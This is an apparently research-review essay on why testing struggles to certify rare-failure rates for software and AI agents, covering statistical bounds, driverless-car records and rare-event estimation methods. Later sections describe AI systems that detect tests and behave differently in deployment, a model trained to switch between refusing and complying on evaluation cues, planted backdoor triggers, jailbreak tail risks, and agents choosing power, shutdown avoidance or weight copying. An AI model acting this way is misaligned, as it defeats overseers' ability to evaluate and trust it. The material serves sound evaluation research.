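Some industries need much lower failure rates. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) discusses the best-known target, fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of flight for critical systems in civil aircraft. This target is less extreme than it sounds, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that met it would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. But by the 3/n bound, supporting it would take about 3 billion hours of testing without a failure, or roughly 340,000 years.

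*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) reached the same conclusion by calculating how long a tester should expect to wait for a failure. If a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, the average wait is over a million years with one copy on test, and still 114 years with 10,000 copies.

Littlewood and Strigini also examined two shortcuts. One is to record how the failure rate falls as programmers fix bugs, and to extrapolate. For one program, the trend implied that programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and that the last of these would take about 340,000 years to cause a failure. Testing finds the bugs that cause frequent failures first, so each fix tends to reduce the failure rate by less than the one before. In data they cite on large systems, about a third of the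 bugs each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

The other shortcut is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority output. If each version fails once in a million runs, and they fail independently, two will fail together only about three times in a trillion. But when John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. An input that is hard for one team is often hard for the others. A company that has a second language model check the invoice agent has no better reason to assume the two fail independently and multiply their failure rates.

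Testing can show more when a system acts rarely and each test is quick. Butler and Finelli calculate that if their system received one input a day, and a tester could check an input in a tenth of a second, testing time would fall to about 16 months. They warn that working out whether each answer was correct often takes longer than running the program. Looking back after 20 years in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) similarly argue that cheap computing has made very long simulated tests feasible, so more of the doubt now concerns whether the simulation and the method of judging results are trustworthy.

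They also deny setting a fixed limit, such as 1 in 10,000, on what anyone can show about software. The limit depends on the system and on how many tests somebody will pay for. Testing the invoice agent against a target of one wrong payment in a million invoices is feasible, because a program can replay invoices faster than they arrive and compare each payment with the list.

### Even odds of another clean run

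A clean run also says something about how long the next one might be. Suppose a program fails at a constant but unknown rate r, and it has just run for t hours without failing. To make a prediction, Littlewood and Strigini use Bayesian inference, which starts from a prior, a probability distribution that describes what an assessor believes about r before the test. They choose a prior that is flat, so it gives the same weight to every failure rate from zero upwards. After t clean hours, the probability that the program will run for another s hours without failing is

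t / (t + s).

When s equals t, this probability is one half. A thousand hours without failure therefore gives only even odds of another thousand, and an assessor would need to have already observed a billion such hours to have even odds of a billion more.

This is the 3/n bound in another form, because the flat prior also gives a 95% probability that r is below 3/t. But the even odds depend on the prior, and nobody would hold this one. It treats a rate between 1,000 and 1,001 failures an hour as just as likely as a rate between 0 and 1. Littlewood and Strigini themselves call it "rather unrealistic". With a prior proportional to 1/√r, which favours low rates, the chance of another t clean hours is 71%. Even then, the assessor has even odds of only 3t more clean hours, so a thousand clean hours would give even odds of 3,000 more, far short of a million.

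Only strong prior beliefs can justify expecting a program to run without failure for much longer than it was tested. In one example, an assessor sees a program run for 1,000 hours without a failure and concludes that it has a 50% chance of lasting a million hours. To reach that conclusion, the assessor must have put the chance at 46% before the test, so the test added only four percentage points.

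Such a belief would need support from other evidence, such as a proof about the design or the developer's record with similar products. A good record provides only limited support. If a developer's last ten products all met the target, and the assessor starts with a flat prior on the developer's success rate, the chance that the next one will meet it is 11/12, or about 92%. This estimate assumes that the new product resembles the old ones, which is doubtful for a new generation of AI models.

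### Driverless cars as a test of the arithmetic

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, applied the bound to driverless cars. In 2013, the US had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher than this, driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars running day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to drive that far.

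A stronger claim takes much longer to test. Suppose the cars are 20% safer than human drivers. Kalra and Paddock estimate that a tester would need 11 billion miles of driving, or about 500 years with the same fleet, to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at 95% confidence.

Waymo, which runs a driverless taxi service in several US cities, reports 271.3 million miles with no human driver through June 2026, almost exactly the smaller of the RAND distances. But RAND's requirement is for miles without a death, and Waymo's safety page gives no separate count of fatal crashes, so we can't tell from that page whether its cars have nearly met the requirement.

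Waymo combines deaths and serious injuries in one category, and reports 55 fewer such crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a reduction of 95%. That implies about three crashes, compared with 58 for the human benchmark. Any fatal crashes must be among those three, unless Waymo could not obtain the police report. If none was fatal, the 95% upper bound is 1.10 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, and if all three were, it is about 2.9. Even 1.10 is above RAND's figure of 1.09 for US drivers in 2013, so the record cannot yet show that Waymo's death rate is lower. Waymo agrees that it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result on deaths. The comparison is also inexact, because RAND's figure covers all US roads and Waymo's analysis covers only surface streets in a few areas.

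The miles also come from many versions of the software and hardware. Waymo pools them because splitting the data would leave too few miles for each version. Pooling makes sense for measuring the service's record so far, but a certificate for the current version would need either that version's own miles or an argument that it is no worse than its predecessors. If the current version had driven 20 million miles without a death, those miles alone would give an upper bound of 15 deaths per 100 million miles.

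For more common harms, the record is strong evidence. Waymo reports 82% fewer crashes with any injury, or 841 fewer, which is far too large a difference to be due to chance. Waymo made the comparison itself, but it used crash reports that it must file with the federal regulator, and it publishes the data so that others can check the results. The results apply to the service as it ran, in places with little snow and with remote staff who help the cars in unusual situations.

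But Waymo collected this evidence by putting the cars on public roads, and Kalra and Paddock wanted to know what anyone could show beforehand. Waymo relies on a safety case to decide whether to release a new version, and uses the crash data to check afterwards that its judgement was sound. A company with an invoice agent could do the same, as long as it can tolerate failures while the evidence accumulates.

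### When tests are not independent

The 3/n bound assumes that each test gives new information. Suppose a tester writes 20 invoices and makes 100 copies of each, with small changes to names and amounts. If the agent always handles the copies of an invoice in the same way, the tester has in effect run only 20 tests. The bound is then about 14%, instead of the 0.15% that 2,000 independent tests would have given.

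Other links between tests are harder to notice. For example, the agent might pay the wrong account only when the supplier database is offline. A tester who runs 3 million invoices in one afternoon, with the database online throughout, would learn nothing about that failure.

Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, worked out what an assessor should conclude when the tests might be linked in this way. Besides the failure probability p, their model includes q, the probability that a test fails if the one just before it failed. The tests are independent if q equals p, while a larger q means that failures cluster and so do successes. In the extreme case where q is 1, every test in a run has the same result, so a system with a failure probability of 1 in 10,000 has a 99.99% chance of passing every test,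 however many there are.

An assessor rarely has enough evidence to justify a complete prior over both p and q. With conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only a few beliefs, such as a distribution for p and a 5% chance that the tests are positively correlated. The method then finds the prior consistent with those beliefs that gives the least confidence in the system.

As clean tests accumulate, this conservative confidence rises to a peak and then falls towards zero. If the prior for p is continuous, this happens for any non-zero chance of positive correlation.

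An example with invented numbers shows how more good news can lower confidence. The invoice agent may fail at most once in 10,000 invoices, and before the test an assessor considers three possibilities:

- The agent fails once in 100,000 invoices, and the tests are independent (90%).
- The agent fails once in 1,000 invoices, and the tests are independent (9%).
- The agent fails once in 1,000 invoices, but every test in the run has the same result (1%).

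The assessor therefore starts out 90% confident that the agent meets the limit. After 7,000 clean tests this rises to 98.8%, because an agent that failed once in 1,000 independent tests would almost certainly have failed by then. After 500,000 clean tests it falls to 38%, and after a million to 0.4%. Even the good agent should have failed about five times in 500,000 tests, but perfectly correlated tests could easily produce a clean run of any length, so a clean run this long suggests that the tests are correlated.

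In this example, one isolated failure in 500,000 tests would raise the assessor's confidence to almost 100%, because it would rule out perfect correlation. In a follow-up, *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, Salako and Zhao (2022) found the same effect in some scenarios: the assessor had less confidence in a system with no failures than in one with a few. They also found that an assessor who starts with too little confidence cannot gain it through testing. In general, though, each additional failure means that the tester has to run many more tests.

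The fall towards zero depends on a questionable assumption in the prior, which gives no weight to the possibility that the agent never fails. If the assessor moves 5 percentage points from the first possibility to this one, confidence settles at about 83%. Salako and Zhao report that such priors seem to bring the conservative answer much closer to the standard one. They also choose a new worst-case prior for each number of tests, so their falling curve does not describe one person's changing beliefs.

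Still, a very long run without failures is a good reason to check whether the test could have detected one. Perhaps the invoices were too easy, or the program that checked the payments was reading the agent's own summary rather than the bank's records.

### Tests that match real use

The other assumption behind the bound is that the tests come from the deployment distribution. One company's deployment distribution is not another's. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, argues that a model has no single failure probability, since each user brings a different mix of tasks. If P(d) is the share of a user's tasks that are of type d, and F(d) is the failure probability on that type, then

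p = Σ P(d) × F(d), summed over all types d.

Suppose the invoice agent pays the wrong account once in a million electronic invoices and once in 1,000 scanned ones. At a company where 1% of invoices are scanned, its failure probability is about 1 in 91,000. At a company where 50% are scanned, it is about 1 in 2,000. The first company could well run 30,000 tests without a failure and correctly conclude that the failure probability is below 1 in 10,000. The second would be wrong to rely on that result, even though it uses the same agent.

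The differences can be large in real models. Zhao cites results for OpenAI's GPT-4o, which scored 90.9% on one set of reading questions and 55.2% on another. A user who drew 90% of their questions from the first kind and 10% from the second would get about 13% wrong answers, while a user with the opposite mix would get about 41%.

Testers also have to match the way people phrase each task. In one study that Zhao describes, changing a prompt's format without changing its meaning shifted LLaMA-2-13B's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. A tester who tries each task in only one format could miss failures that people who format their prompts differently see every day.

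Many safety tests are not designed to match real use. A red team looks for the inputs most likely to cause trouble, which is the best way to find faults but a poor way to estimate how often they will cause failures. Zhao illustrates this with the 5,000-year faults from the old software data. Removing a hundred of them prevents one failure every 50 years, while removing a single fault that shows up every five years prevents ten times as many. So the number of faults a red team finds, or fails to find, does not give a failure rate.

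The bound also depends on how reliably failures are detected. If the checker notices only half of them, the bound on the true failure probability after n apparently clean tests is 6/n. A program can reliably check whether an account is on the list, but people or other models have to judge whether a reply was misleading. Zhao notes that model judges have biases, such as favouring longer answers.

Within these limits, testing can support useful claims. In Zhao's example, a company accepts a customer-support model only with 95% confidence that fewer than 2.5% of billing conversations end in a serious failure. If the test conversations are independent and typical of that company's customers, 119 without a serious failure are enough. For the invoice agent, tests are harder to keep representative, because thieves will change their methods once they see what the agent accepts. The agent may also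 behave differently if it recognises a test.

### Soundness, completeness and finite evidence

Agarwal claims more broadly that no checking procedure can be sound, complete and tractable at once, although any two are possible. One part of the argument concerns the worst-case hardness of verifying neural networks and programs, and the other concerns finite evidence.

A tractable procedure can test only finitely many inputs. Agarwal assumes that for any finite list of inputs, some aligned system and some misaligned system give identical outputs. This is reasonable for large networks, since a network can behave well on any given list and badly elsewhere. A procedure that relies only on those outputs must either certify both systems or refuse both. It is therefore either unsound, because it certifies a misaligned system, or incomplete, because it refuses an aligned one.

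Agarwal's toy system, which outputs 1 for every input above θ and counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05, turns this into a number. Let τ stand for the boundary between aligned and misaligned values of θ. A tester tries n inputs between 0 and 1, which divide that range into n + 1 intervals. At least one interval has a width of 1/(n + 1) or more. Now put τ in the middle of that interval. Systems with θ just below τ are aligned and systems with θ just above it are not, but they all give the same outputs on every tested input. A sound tester must refuse them all, including the aligned ones in the lower half of the interval. The tester therefore misses a range of aligned systems with a width of at least

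1 / (2(n + 1)).

With nine evenly spaced tests, this is 0.05, so if τ is 0.05 the tester can refuse every aligned system.

The proof places the boundary after the tester has chosen the inputs, but a real tester reads the specification first. In the toy example, the specification puts the boundary at 0.05, so the obvious input to try is 0.05. If the system outputs 1, θ is below 0.05 and the system is aligned. If it outputs 0, θ is at least 0.05, and the system is misaligned unless θ is exactly 0.05. A tester who uses this one test and passes the system only if it outputs 1 will never pass a misaligned system, and will fail an aligned one only when θ is exactly 0.05.

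The bound also fails for a tester who chooses each input based on earlier results. Such a tester can start at 0.5 and halve the range that contains θ with each test. After nine tests the remaining range is 1/512 wide, so the tester misses less than 0.2% of the possible values of θ wherever the boundary is, rather than the 5% that the formula requires.

The proof covers only checkers that learn about the system by trying inputs, although Agarwal says that even a fast solver for NP-hard problems would leave the barrier in place. It does not apply to a white-box checker, which can read θ, and the paper's own experiment uses one. Agarwal trained a network with 32 hidden units to keep its output above 0.5 on a square of inputs, then applied interval bound propagation. The method certified up to 49% of the square, which contains infinitely many inputs, and was inconclusive for 64% or more.

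Agarwal treats the failure on the whole square as an instance of the theorem, but loose intervals explain it just as well. With two inputs and 32 units, the network has at most 529 linear regions, and a computer can check them all almost instantly. The network was also only 95% accurate on a grid of test points, so it may break the rule somewhere. If it does, it was correct not to certify the whole square.

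The limit on black-box testing still holds for systems with no helpful structure. The toy system has such structure because a single output reveals something about every other input, whereas a good result on one invoice reveals much less about the next. The wider claim about soundness, completeness and tractability also still holds for white-box checking of neural networks in general, given the hardness results and assuming P ≠ NP.

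Random testing loses a little soundness and a lot of completeness, but in known amounts. In the toy example, a tester can certify the system if it outputs 1 on 59 randomly drawn inputs in a row. A misaligned system with θ = 0.06 will pass 2.6% of the time. An aligned system with θ = 0.04 will pass only 9% of the time, so the tester will usually refuse to certify it.

The same problem arises with the invoice agent. If the limit is one wrong payment in a million and the tester requires 3 million invoices with no wrong payments, an agent with half the permitted failure rate has only a 22% chance of passing. To pass such an agent more often without lowering the standard, the tester must run many more tests or learn more from each one.

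## Estimating failures too rare to appear in tests

Plain sampling measures a failure rate by counting failures, so it needs a lot of them. If the invoice agent pays a stranger with probability p, a tester who runs it n times expects pn failures, give or take about √(pn). The relative error ε is therefore about 1/√(pn), and the number of runs required is

n ≈ 1/(p·ε²).

Estimating a failure probability of p = 10^-5 with an error of 10% takes 10 million runs, about 100 of which end in failure. If each run takes a minute, one machine would need 19 years. For p = 10^-9, the same error requires 100 billion runs. The 3/n bound takes fewer runs but gives only an upper limit on p.

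Researchers have found ways to estimate rare failures with far fewer runs. Each method replaces the missing runs with an assumption, and anyone who uses the estimate in a certificate needs evidence for that assumption.

### Extrapolating from near misses

A model's answers are partly random, so a query that is refused on one attempt may get a harmful answer on another. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call the chance of a harmful answer the query's elicitation probability. A pass-or-fail test treats two refused queries alike, even if one would get a harmful answer once in 100 attempts and the other once in a billion.

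Safety-trained models often answer a harmful query safely but would answer it harmfully if sampled enough times. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of several such models on 313 harmful queries. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the queries harmfully when it always chose the most likely next token. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each query, it answered 74.0% of the queries harmfully at least once.

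Jones and colleagues use the highest elicitation probabilities in a small test to predict the highest in a much larger deployment. They convert each probability q into a score, −ln(−ln q). According to extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, the top end of a distribution approaches one of three shapes under fairly general conditions. If that shape is Gumbel, the expected highest score among n queries rises linearly with log n. The researchers fit a line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it.

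Suppose the most dangerous of 100 queries has an elicitation probability of 10^-8, and the most dangerous of 1,000 has one of 10^-4. The exponent has halved, and on a straight line it halves again with every tenfold increase in queries, so the forecast is 10^-2 for 10,000 queries and 10^-1 for 100,000. A test that took one answer to each of 1,000 queries would probably show no failures, but over 100,000 queries in deployment the company should expect one that produces the failure one time in ten.

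To test the method on misuse, the researchers had a version of Claude write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the risk from the most dangerous query among 10,000 to 90,000. To save computation, they mostly measured the probability that the model would produce one fixed sentence of instructions. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but some missed by far more, so the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. A simpler method that fits a curve to all the scores had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It also underestimated the risk, which is more dangerous than overestimating it, 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the extreme-value method.

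They also gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions in which it could choose to gain power, avoid shutdown or copy its weights elsewhere, and varied its standing instructions. On average, the forecast of the highest probability of a bad choice was off by 5 percentage points. The error was 14 points on questions where no instructions in the test had made the bad choice more likely than not, which are the questions where forecasts matter most. A model may also act differently as an agent than its answers to multiple-choice questions suggest.

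These estimates assume a smooth tail, meaning that the worst queries in deployment lie on the line fitted to the worst queries in the test. Jones and colleagues could check this only for deployments up to about 1,000 times the size of the test, because checking requires running the larger set too. Estimates for a service with billions of queries a day have to extend the line much further, with no data to check it against.

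The forecast would miss the planted trigger described earlier, a 20-character string in an invoice note, because ordinary invoices get the same scores whether or not the agent has the trigger. Even without a trigger, small changes in wording can greatly change the chance of failure. Angell and colleagues estimated that one query had about a 1 in 8 million chance of getting a harmful answer from Llama-3.1-8B. They also tested 25 innocent-looking rewordings, and the one most likely to get a harmful answer had a 28% chance.

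Safety training does not necessarily make rare failures easier to forecast. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) points out that if training lowers every risk score by the same factor, the tail of the score distribution keeps its shape, so a forecast may still be too low. The paper proposes fine-tuning agents to make their worst cases more predictable. Developers would then aim for a smooth tail, but a certifier would still have to check that the training had produced one.

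### Splitting a failure into likelier steps

A rare failure is easier to measure as the last of several common steps. Suppose a score measures how close each run of the invoice agent came to paying a stranger, and the tester sets six levels, the last of which is an actual payment. If one run in ten reaches the first level, one in ten of those reaches the second, and so on, the probability of a payment is

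0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 10^-6.

The tester runs 1,000 cases and keeps the 100 or so that reach the first level. To get 1,000 cases for the next stage, the tester copies these and changes each copy slightly at random, rejecting any change that takes the copy back below the level. After six stages, the tester multiplies the six measured fractions together.

With 1,000 independent samples, each fraction has a relative error of √(0.9/(0.1 × 1,000)), or about 9.5%. Over six stages the error grows by a factor of √6, to about 23%. Plain sampling would need about 18 million runs to reach the same accuracy, instead of 6,000. In practice the copies resemble one another, so the real error is larger, but the method can still need far fewer runs than plain sampling.

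The method assumes that the score rises as the system approaches a failure. For the invoice agent, the score might be the probability the model assigns to a forbidden payment request. This could work if the agent drifts into error gradually. With the planted trigger, however, an invoice note with 19 of the 20 characters right scores no higher than one with none, so the stages get no closer to the failure.

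In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) tested splitting on small language models with one, two or four layers. The rare event was the model picking one particular target token as the most likely next token after random text. Its probability was between 10^-9 and 10^-5, and an earlier team had found reference values by running about 4 billion random texts. The score was the target's lead over the best other token. Text cannot change by tiny amounts, so Parulekar and Liu applied the random changes to the numbers inside the model's final layer.

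The best method depended on the scoring rule. When the rule penalized overestimates and underestimates about equally, splitting beat the strongest alternative on the one- and four-layer models and roughly tied with it on the two-layer model. When the rule penalized underestimates much more, the alternative did better because it tends to overestimate. A certifier would probably prefer the second rule and therefore the alternative method.

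Another flaw in earlier evaluations was that their measure of error became infinite whenever a method returned an estimate of zero, as some do for the rarest events. To avoid this, the evaluators first adjusted the estimates using the true probabilities, which are unknown in real cases. Parulekar and Liu's measure stays finite at zero, so it needs no such adjustment.

The errors still varied widely across target tokens, with a spread of 0.6 to 3.1 orders of magnitude depending on the method and setting. Parulekar and Liu say their estimates are not certified bounds, partly because some internal states their method finds may not correspond to any text.

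#### Learning the score from examples

*SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses examples to derive a score for how close a model came to a harmful answer, since no ready-made score exists. Each response is run through a safety model, Llama-Guard-3-8B, and the score depends on where the response falls in that model's internal representation relative to known failures.

On images of handwritten digits, the method's errors were 400 to 500 times smaller than those of standard splitting. But the average failure probability in that test was 0.4%, which plain sampling can easily measure. The researchers also tried the method on jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. For Llama-3.1-8B, the method's estimates differed from the reference values by 2.6% on average.

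The reference values were uncertain by about 28%, so this is less impressive than it sounds. The attacks also succeeded 5–25% of the time. Successful attacks counted as rare only because the researchers multiplied this rate by an assumed share of attackers among users, such as 1 in 1,000, and treated everyone else as harmless.

The score also needs calibration on labelled failures. When Wang and colleagues switched to another style of attack and kept the old calibration, the error was about 42%. Recalibrating cut it to 2.9%, but that requires examples of the new attack, and a certifier has no examples of attacks that are still unknown.

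Wang and colleagues also prove that, under their assumptions, the estimate is at most 20 times the true probability, with 95% confidence. The theorem does not limit how far the estimate can fall below the true probability, which is the bound a certifier needs.

### Sampling from a model that fails more often

A tester can also use importance sampling, which makes failures common and then corrects for the change. The tester alters a copy of the model so that the copy fails often, then samples from it. The tester weights each failure by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the copy.

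Suppose the original writes a certain forbidden payment request once in a million runs, and the copy writes it once in ten runs. Each appearance has a weight of 10^-6/0.1 = 10^-5. In 1,000 samples from the copy, the tester sees the request about 100 times, and the estimate is 100 × 10^-5/1,000 = 10^-6, which matches the original's true rate.

Angell and colleagues make the copy by adding a vector to the model's internal activations, which pushes the model towards harmful answers. They could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples, and generally needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling would.

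Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, train the copy instead. At each step they sample from the current copy and adjust its parameters to strengthen a signal that tends to accompany the failure, while penalizing drift from the original model. The penalty grows if the importance weights become too uneven. After 300 steps they freeze the copy and use fresh samples for the estimate.

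The researchers tested this on 319 events with GPT-2 Small and a version of Google's Gemma-2 with about 2.6 billion parameters. The rarest events had probabilities around 10^-9. Most events were the appearance of a chosen token in a text of 10 to 50 tokens. Such events have little to do with safety, but they let the researchers calculate accurate reference values.

For GPT-2 events rarer than 10^-7, 128 samples typically gave an estimate within a factor of about 15 of the true probability 95% of the time. For events in 50-token texts with probabilities between 10^-8 and 10^-7, getting within a factor of ten 95% of the time took about 1,100 samples, compared with 92 million for plain sampling. The saving on these events was still more than 800-fold after accounting for training the copy.

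The gains were much smaller for more complicated events. In one set of five events, each required three chosen words to appear in any order. Estimating the rarest, which had a probability of about 4 in a million, took one-eleventh as much computation as plain sampling, but estimating the other four took more than plain sampling. A harmful series of tool calls is probably more like these events than like the appearance of a single word.

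Long outputs are another obstacle. The importance weight is a product of one ratio per token, so small errors in the ratios multiply. If every ratio is 1% too high over 1,000 tokens, the weight is too high by a factor of about 21,000. An agent's run can easily be that long.

Importance sampling also assumes that the copy covers every important route to failure. Suppose the invoice agent has two ways to pay a thief, with probabilities of 10^-6 and 10^-5. Training makes the first common in the copy but reduces the probability of the second to one in a billion. Almost every test will then give an estimate of about 10^-6, an eleventh of the true rate. The estimate is correct on average only because about one sample in a billion would take the second route, with a weight of 10,000. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot use the weights they observe to certify that the copy covers routes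 they have not seen.

The method is better at showing that a system is unsafe than that it is safe. The original model could have produced every failure the tester finds, and anyone with the weights can calculate how likely it was to do so. For a given prompt, the probabilities of the distinct failures found add up to a lower bound on the true failure rate, but a certifier needs an upper bound.

### Calculating from the weights

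A certifier can calculate the average output of a single hidden unit without sampling. If the input to a ReLU unit follows a standard normal distribution, the average output is exactly 1/√(2π), or about 0.40. Estimating it from 10,000 random inputs would typically leave an error of about 1.5%.

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) extends this idea to whole networks. The method starts with the distribution of the inputs and calculates how each layer changes it, tracking averages, correlations between units and higher-order corrections, without running any inputs through the network. The approximation works because each unit in a wide random network sums many small, nearly independent contributions, and such sums are approximately normally distributed.

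With 256 units per layer, the best versions of Wu and colleagues' method were around 1,000 times as efficient as plain sampling for two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times as efficient for four. They also beat quasi-Monte Carlo sampling, which spreads the inputs evenly and was at most about ten times as efficient as plain sampling. With eight hidden layers, the most detailed versions did worse than plain sampling. Wu and colleagues proved that their method outperforms plain sampling on wide enough networks of fixed depth with polynomial activation functions.

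The method's advantage over plain sampling was larger for rare events. In networks with four hidden layers, it estimated probabilities of around 1 in 570,000 with an error below 30%, using about as much computation as 5,695 samples. By the formula for plain sampling, that accuracy would take about 6 million samples.

But these networks were untrained, with random weights. Training adjusts the weights together, so a calculation that treats them as independent can be badly wrong. The planted trigger is an extreme case, because someone has arranged the weights to produce one particular failure. Wu and colleagues suggest treating a trained network as part structure and part randomness, which would probably require a record of its training, but they leave this to future work. The method also needs a formula for the distribution of inputs, and nobody has one for invoices.

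If this calculation could be made to work, developers could train a model to avoid a failure that had never occurred, by lowering its calculated probability. To rely on the calculation, a certifier would have to show that the trained network is close enough to random for the calculation to hold for that failure. That may be almost as hard as ruling out the failure directly.

### Failures outside the assumed distribution

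Each of these estimates depends on a distribution that researchers chose, whether queries written by Claude, random text or the possible answers to one prompt. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimates how often 12 models, including two frontier models, consume extreme amounts of computing resources. Its estimates varied substantially with the assumed distribution of prompts.

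Even a perfect method for estimating failure probability under an assumed distribution misses failures on inputs that the distribution leaves out. Suppose such a method puts the invoice agent's failure probability at 10^-6. If 1 invoice in 1,000 is of a kind that the distribution leaves out, and the agent fails on 1% of those, they add 10^-5 to the failure probability, ten times the original estimate.

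A thief would look for those invoices. Jones and colleagues did not study such shifts, and they acknowledge that attackers may adapt their queries to the model. They suggest tracking the highest elicitation probability during deployment to measure how close the model is to failing. This would help with new kinds of query once they start to arrive, provided the first one does not succeed.

The methods also miss any failure that the judge does not detect. Angell and colleagues use a language model as the judge, and warn that a sufficiently capable misaligned system could cause harm that the judge would miss. More samples would not help, because the judge could make the same mistake every time. They also would not help if the model detected the test and behaved differently in deployment.

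## Whether behaviour under test predicts behaviour in deployment

The bounds from sampling assume that a system behaves the same way in a test as in real use. Volkswagen's diesel cars violated that assumption. Their software detected the standard emissions test and cut pollution while it lasted, so more laboratory runs would never have revealed what the cars emitted on the road. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) uses this example to argue that testers must allow for AI systems that act strategically. Such a system only has to behave as if it were reasoning about the test, whether or not it has consciousness or desires.

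A model has evaluation awareness if it can tell tests from real use. The invoice agent might notice a supplier called Test Company Ltd, a bank that replies faster than real banks do, or an inbox without spam. If it paid strangers only when it found none of these signs, it could pass 3 million tests and start paying thieves on its first day in deployment.

Two things determine how far the test results mislead: how well the agent tells tests from real use, and how much its behaviour depends on the answer. Suppose it takes a share s of tests for tests, and mistakes a share t of real situations for tests. It fails with probability f_T when it takes a situation for a test and f_R when it takes it for real. If nothing else differs between the two settings, then

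deployment failure rate − test failure rate = (s − t) × (f_R − f_T).

The agent fails equally often in tests and in deployment if it can't tell them apart, or if it can but behaves the same way in both. Suppose instead that it recognises 90% of tests (s) and mistakes 10% of real use for tests (t), and that it fails in one in a million cases when it believes it is being tested (f_T) and 1 in 1,000 when it believes it is in real use (f_R). It then fails in about 1 in 10,000 tests and about 9 in 10,000 cases in deployment. If it recognises every test and never mistakes real use for one, it fails in one in a million tests and 1 in 1,000 cases in deployment.

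### Two systems with the same test record

Santos-Grueiro (2026) formalises this worry as a theorem in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*. A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose its actions. It gives π(a | h, z), the probability that the agent takes action a given the interaction so far, h, and any sign, z, of whether it is being tested.

The theorem assumes that the tester observes only finitely many interactions, that the policy may depend on z, and that two possible systems act alike in every tested interaction but differently in some others. The tester therefore cannot tell from the results which system they tested, as in Agarwal's argument about finite lists of inputs. This holds even if the replies are random, because both systems give each reply with the same probability in the tested interactions, so every test record is equally likely under both.

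The conclusion depends almost entirely on the third assumption, which assumes the existence of the pair of systems that people worry about. Extra data of the same kind doesn't help, because tests that always contain z will never reveal a fault that appears only when z is absent.

In Santos-Grueiro's worked example, an agent has to cross a 10 × 10 grid to a goal without stepping in lava. In all 1,000 test layouts, blue guardrails surround the bridge. In deployment the lava is no safer, but the guardrails are there only half the time. One agent avoids lava with or without guardrails. The other also aims to take as few steps as possible. It follows the safe path when guardrail density is above 0.9, and otherwise takes a risky shortcut through the lava.

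| Agent | Failures in 100,000 test episodes | Failures in 100,000 deployment episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Always avoids lava | 9 | 24 |
| Takes the shortcut when guardrails are missing | 8 | 48,381 |

The dangerous agent did slightly better in the tests. It failed 8 times, so a tester who trusted the sampling arithmetic would conclude with 95% confidence that it fails less than 0.015% of the time. In deployment, it failed at over 3,000 times that rate.

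The system failed about 97% of the time when guardrails were missing, so testing it on a single layout without them would probably have exposed the problem. The theorem matters for signs that nobody thought to vary, since testers can vary any sign they have thought of.

Santos-Grueiro also built such a system from a real language model, Llama-3.2-3B, using about 1,500 training examples. The model learned to output the label REFUSE when its instructions said it was under evaluation and COMPLY when they said it was deployed. It chose correctly every time on new prompts. Language models can therefore learn this kind of switch, but the training rewarded the switch directly, so the experiment is not evidence that ordinary training would produce one. The model had also learned to recognise a phrase rather than the general idea of a test. When Santos-Grueiro reworded the instructions without changing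 their meaning, it gave the right label in only 459 of 2,880 cases, and 959 of the 960 valid labels it produced were REFUSE.

A certifier could try to remove every sign of testing. Santos-Grueiro proves that the gap between an agent's behaviour in tests and in deployment is at most √(2I), where I measures how much the agent's observations reveal about which of the two it is in. A simpler bound uses a, the probability that the best possible guesser can tell a test from a real case, given everything the agent can observe and equal numbers of each. The agent's failure rates in the two settings differ by at most 2a − 1. If the guesser is right 55% of the time, the rates could differ by up to 10 percentage points. To support a limit of one failure in a million, a could be no higher than 50.00005%, and confirming that would take around a trillion trials. Replaying real invoices comes closest to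 removing those signs, but the bank's replies still have to be simulated unless the company is willing to send real money.

### Tests that are either dangerous or uninformative

Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue in *Regulating advanced artificial agents* that testing fails completely for some future systems. These are long-term planning agents, which are designed to prefer whichever plan they expect to better serve a given goal over a long time horizon. The main example is an agent trained by reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns reward. The argument depends on four premises.

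1. The agent plans over a long horizon far more effectively than people do, and people can get in the way of its goal, for instance by withholding reward.
2. This gives it a strong incentive to take people out of the loop if it has the opportunity.
3. It is capable enough to succeed if the opportunity is real.
4. It can tell a real opportunity from a staged one, and it can work out that only agents that pass the test get deployed.

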